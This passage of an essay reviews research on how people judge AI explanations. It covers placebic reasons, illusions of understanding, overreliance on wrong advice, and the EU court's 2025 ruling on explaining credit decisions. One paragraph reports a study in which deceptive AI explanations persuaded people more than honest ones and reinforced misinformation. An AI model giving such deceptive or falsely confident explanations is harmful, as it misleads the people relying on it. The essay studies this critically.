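| 7. The explanations did not contradict each other | 5 |
| 8. Most people would quickly learn to understand them | 3 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
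| 10. The explanations came promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, so the score is 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2 and a user who is neutral about everything gives 0.6, so 0.86 is less impressive than it looks. Agreement always counts in the explanation's favour, so a polite user who agrees with every statement gives 0.8. The usability scale avoids this problem by mixing favourable and unfavourable statements. Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the steps between neighbouring answers may not be equal, which makes adding the ratings questionable.

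A larger problem is that users' ratings of all ten statements are opinions. The doctor strongly agreed that the explanations helped with understanding causes, but was neutral about whether the data included the relevant ones. The scale doesn't test whether a user's beliefs about causes are true, so a user who confidently learned something false could give the same ratings.

### Reasons with nothing in them

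People sometimes respond to the form of an explanation even when it has no content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe an experiment with 120 people at a photocopier in a New York university. Just before someone started copying, an experimenter asked to use the machine first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed:

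| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 | 6 of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 | 6 of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 | 10 of 24 |

Asking to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies" adds nothing to the request, since everyone who uses a photocopier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues found that this empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. They concluded that people were following a habit of granting small requests that come with a reason.

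The groups were small, and one of the two experimenters knew what result the researchers expected. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with 82 people, found that some kinds of reason produced less compliance than others. This suggests that people pay more attention to the content of a reason than the original result implies.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with software. Their 30 participants used a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group read that the app used age, weight and height to calculate nutritional needs, and saw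 how certain each recommendation was.

| Group of ten | Trusted the algorithm | Felt they understood the processing | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Empty explanation | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Real explanation | 10 | 6 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the processing after empty explanations than after real ones, although four people in the "real" group strongly felt that they did, compared with nobody in the "empty" group. With only ten people per group, these differences could be due to chance. All the participants had a background in information technology, and they were choosing lunch for a fictional person. That task is comparable to the small favours at the photocopier, but not to a decision about surgery.

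The "real" explanations were not faithful either. They described a calculation that never took place, because Eiband and colleagues had not built a working recommender. Participants had no way to know this, and nobody could have discovered it from their trust ratings.

Other experiments with poor explanations have had mixed results. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task that was hard to judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted it significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite tendency in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, where they asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. People may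 find it easier to resist a bad reason when they already have an opinion, as almost anyone can about a song.

### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate how well they can explain things, even without help from a machine. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants in their study rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

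The illusion mainly affects explanations. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) notes that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. This may be because people know what it takes to name a capital city but have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would include. They may also mistake being able to name a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports the illusion in experts as well as novices. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* replicated the drop in ratings for political policies with a much larger sample than earlier studies.

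Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP attributions produce the same illusion. They trained a random forest, a combination of 100 decision trees, to predict from seven features whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which red cells raised the predicted risk and blue cells lowered it. They could also invent an applicant and see the prediction. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online, and they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages:

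| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | (no rating) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The attributions made the online participants feel that they understood the model better. But on average they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so someone who guessed would get about 1.87 right on average. The supervised participants did only slightly better, at 2.85, although they had spent more than twice as long exploring the attributions. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any attributions.

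This is good evidence that people overrated what they had learned, but it is less clear that the illusion Rozenblit and Keil described was the cause. In the online group, writing an explanation hardly lowered the ratings. They fell only after people saw their scores, and almost anyone who does badly on a test will rate themselves lower afterwards. The study also had no group that answered the questions without seeing attributions, so it does not show how much the attributions helped.

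The questions also required more than attributions provide. The participants had to predict the output for new applicants, and a single attribution may reveal almost nothing about them, as Günther and colleagues proved. Chromik's participants saw many attributions but still had to work out how the features combined.

People can also read too much into a correct explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested 200 people with four kinds of faithful explanation, including feature importance and counterfactuals, and found that participants drew conclusions about matters the explanations had left open. For example, an applicant who is correctly told that an income of £45,000 would have secured them a loan might conclude that £45,000 is enough for everybody, though the counterfactual describes only their own case.

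### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Decisions are the hardest of the four measures to collect, so many researchers use substitutes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, examined whether two common substitutes give the right answer. They showed people 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether the share of fat in each was above a certain level. It was right 75 per cent of the time and explained itself in one of two ways:

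- **Similar plates.** It showed four photographs of food that it had classified as similar.
- **Ingredients.** It listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged food themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
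| Trust when judging the food (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred explanations that showed similar plates. When they judged the food themselves, they preferred explanations that listed ingredients, even though these made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. A researcher who relied on the prediction task or on people's preferences would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about at least one of the explanations. Some errors were easy to see by comparing the photographs. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

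Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredients tiring to think about and accepted the advice to save effort. In the prediction task, people had to think about the explanation because they needed it to answer. A small third study supports this. Eleven people judged the food while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. The researchers repeated both larger experiments and got the same main results.

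The explanations helped overall. People were right 46 per cent of the time without advice, 68 per cent with advice alone and 74 per cent with advice and explanations, which is about how often the AI would have been right on its own.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with more than 1,500 participants. People accepted the AI's recommendations more often when they came with explanations, including when the recommendations were wrong. People and the AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. Accepting more recommendations helps when they are right and hurts when they are wrong, so the two effects can cancel out.

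Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people can avoid accepting bad advice. They think people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of getting it right. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for a maze's exit with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was much easier to check than the maze was to solve. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer paid more.

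Mazes are unusual because all the evidence is visible, so anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it goes through a wall. A doctor who is told that asthma lowers a patient's risk cannot check the claim this way, because the relevant facts about hospitals are not on the screen. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, explanations prevent mistakes mainly when people can easily compare them with something they know or can see.

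*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. The experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, used many kinds of explanation, so some kinds may still help, but the result is evidence against expecting an improvement merely because a system offers explanations.

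### Long answers from language models

Language models can produce explanations of any length on almost any subject. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied how these explanations affect people's confidence in a model's answers. Participants saw a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

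With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that the text expressed doubt when the probability was low. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came from information about the model's reliability and did not require people to know more about the subject of the question.

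Longer explanations do not always increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from a different kind of program, which chooses its actions using stored beliefs, desires and intentions. People trusted the program less when they got a full explanation of an action than when they got none, perhaps because the full explanations were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason the program did one thing rather than another, led to more trust than full ones, and the system deserved that trust. This fits Miller's finding that people usually want a contrast. But people did not consistently prefer the contrastive explanations. The researchers suggest that some participants had never expected the alternative action, so they were not wondering why the program had not taken it.

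Length may have had a different effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments because fluent text from a language model can be long and still easy to read. Fluent text can also support a false claim. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also think they know whatever they could easily get from an AI, especially if they mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one.

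### What recipients already know

People who know a subject should be better at spotting a bad explanation. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) that compared two tasks. One was predicting whether a defendant would offend again, which people felt they knew something about, and the other was predicting what kind of trees grow on a piece of land, which they knew little about. Feature attributions helped people with the first task in several ways, including knowing when to trust the model. With the second, many of the explanations did not help people understand the model, recognize its uncertainty or trust it appropriately.

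This supports the view that recipients supply part of an explanation. When an attribution shows that the number of earlier arrests raised a prediction, people can use their own beliefs about how crime works to judge whether that makes sense. But those beliefs may be wrong, and the comparison is between tasks, not between experts and novices on the same task.

Expertise does not always protect people from misleading machine advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference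 between the two declines was not statistically significant. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the clinicians had the medical knowledge to see that, but such knowledge helps only if people use it when they look at an explanation.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose using language models to explain why a system's recommendation makes sense, in words that suit the reader. If a system recommends a different dose of a drug, they argue, a nurse needs to know why the change makes medical sense and gains little from learning that age contributed +0.12 and kidney function +0.15. They base their proposal on theories of explanation and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They have drawn example screens but have not shown that nurses make better decisions with them.

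Their proposal replaces an explanation of the model with an explanation of the world. This could meet the content requirement, and the nurse could check the explanation against what she knows. But if she finds the reason convincing, she may overlook a faulty kidney reading that led the system to choose the dose. Meske and colleagues recognize that someone must make sure such explanations are faithful as well as medically correct.

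### What approval shows

User approval is most relevant to the recipient requirement, because people can usually tell whether a text uses words they know and answers their question. But Chromik and colleagues found that people are worse at judging how much they have learned from it, so even for this requirement, testing users' understanding is better than asking them for a rating.

Approval is weak evidence that an output meets the content requirement. A false explanation can be as clear and convincing as a true one, and most people who ask for an explanation do so because they don't know the answer. Approval is stronger evidence when it comes from people who have checked the content. If a lung specialist approves the asthma explanation after comparing it with hospital records, the evidence comes from the records.

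An output that people disapprove of can still explain a program. *EUCA* (2021) describes a study in which 1,150 people made drawings for a program to recognize. People who then saw similar drawings felt that they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Counterfactual examples did not always improve people's opinion of the program, because they exposed its limitations. A person who learns something true about why a program fails may like both the program and the explanation less.

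A better test of an explanation of the world would check some of the abilities Hills lists, for instance by asking recipients how asthmatics with pneumonia would do at a hospital that sends them home. Chromik and colleagues tested what people could predict about a model, and Buçinca and colleagues tested how well people judged plates of food, but neither study tested what people had learned about causes. Some recipients would answer correctly from prior knowledge. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation, which would help show how much the content contributes.

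### What the law requires

People are sometimes entitled to an explanation whether or not it would satisfy them. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase means in her case, C-203/22, in February 2025.

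The court held that the woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her personal data to reach its result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

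The ruling combines a form of the recipient requirement with a demand for faithfulness. A faithful formula can still fail because the woman cannot understand it, and a simple story fails if the agency did not decide that way. She needs both because the law also gives her the right to contest the decision, which she cannot do if she does not understand the reasons given or if they played no part in it. She is not entitled to learn why people with her financial history default more often, if they do. The court was concerned with an explanation of the model, so the agency needs to know its own procedure but not what causes people to miss payments.

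The court ruled that an agency that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. That authority or court can also compare the explanation with the procedure, which the applicant could not do from the explanation alone.
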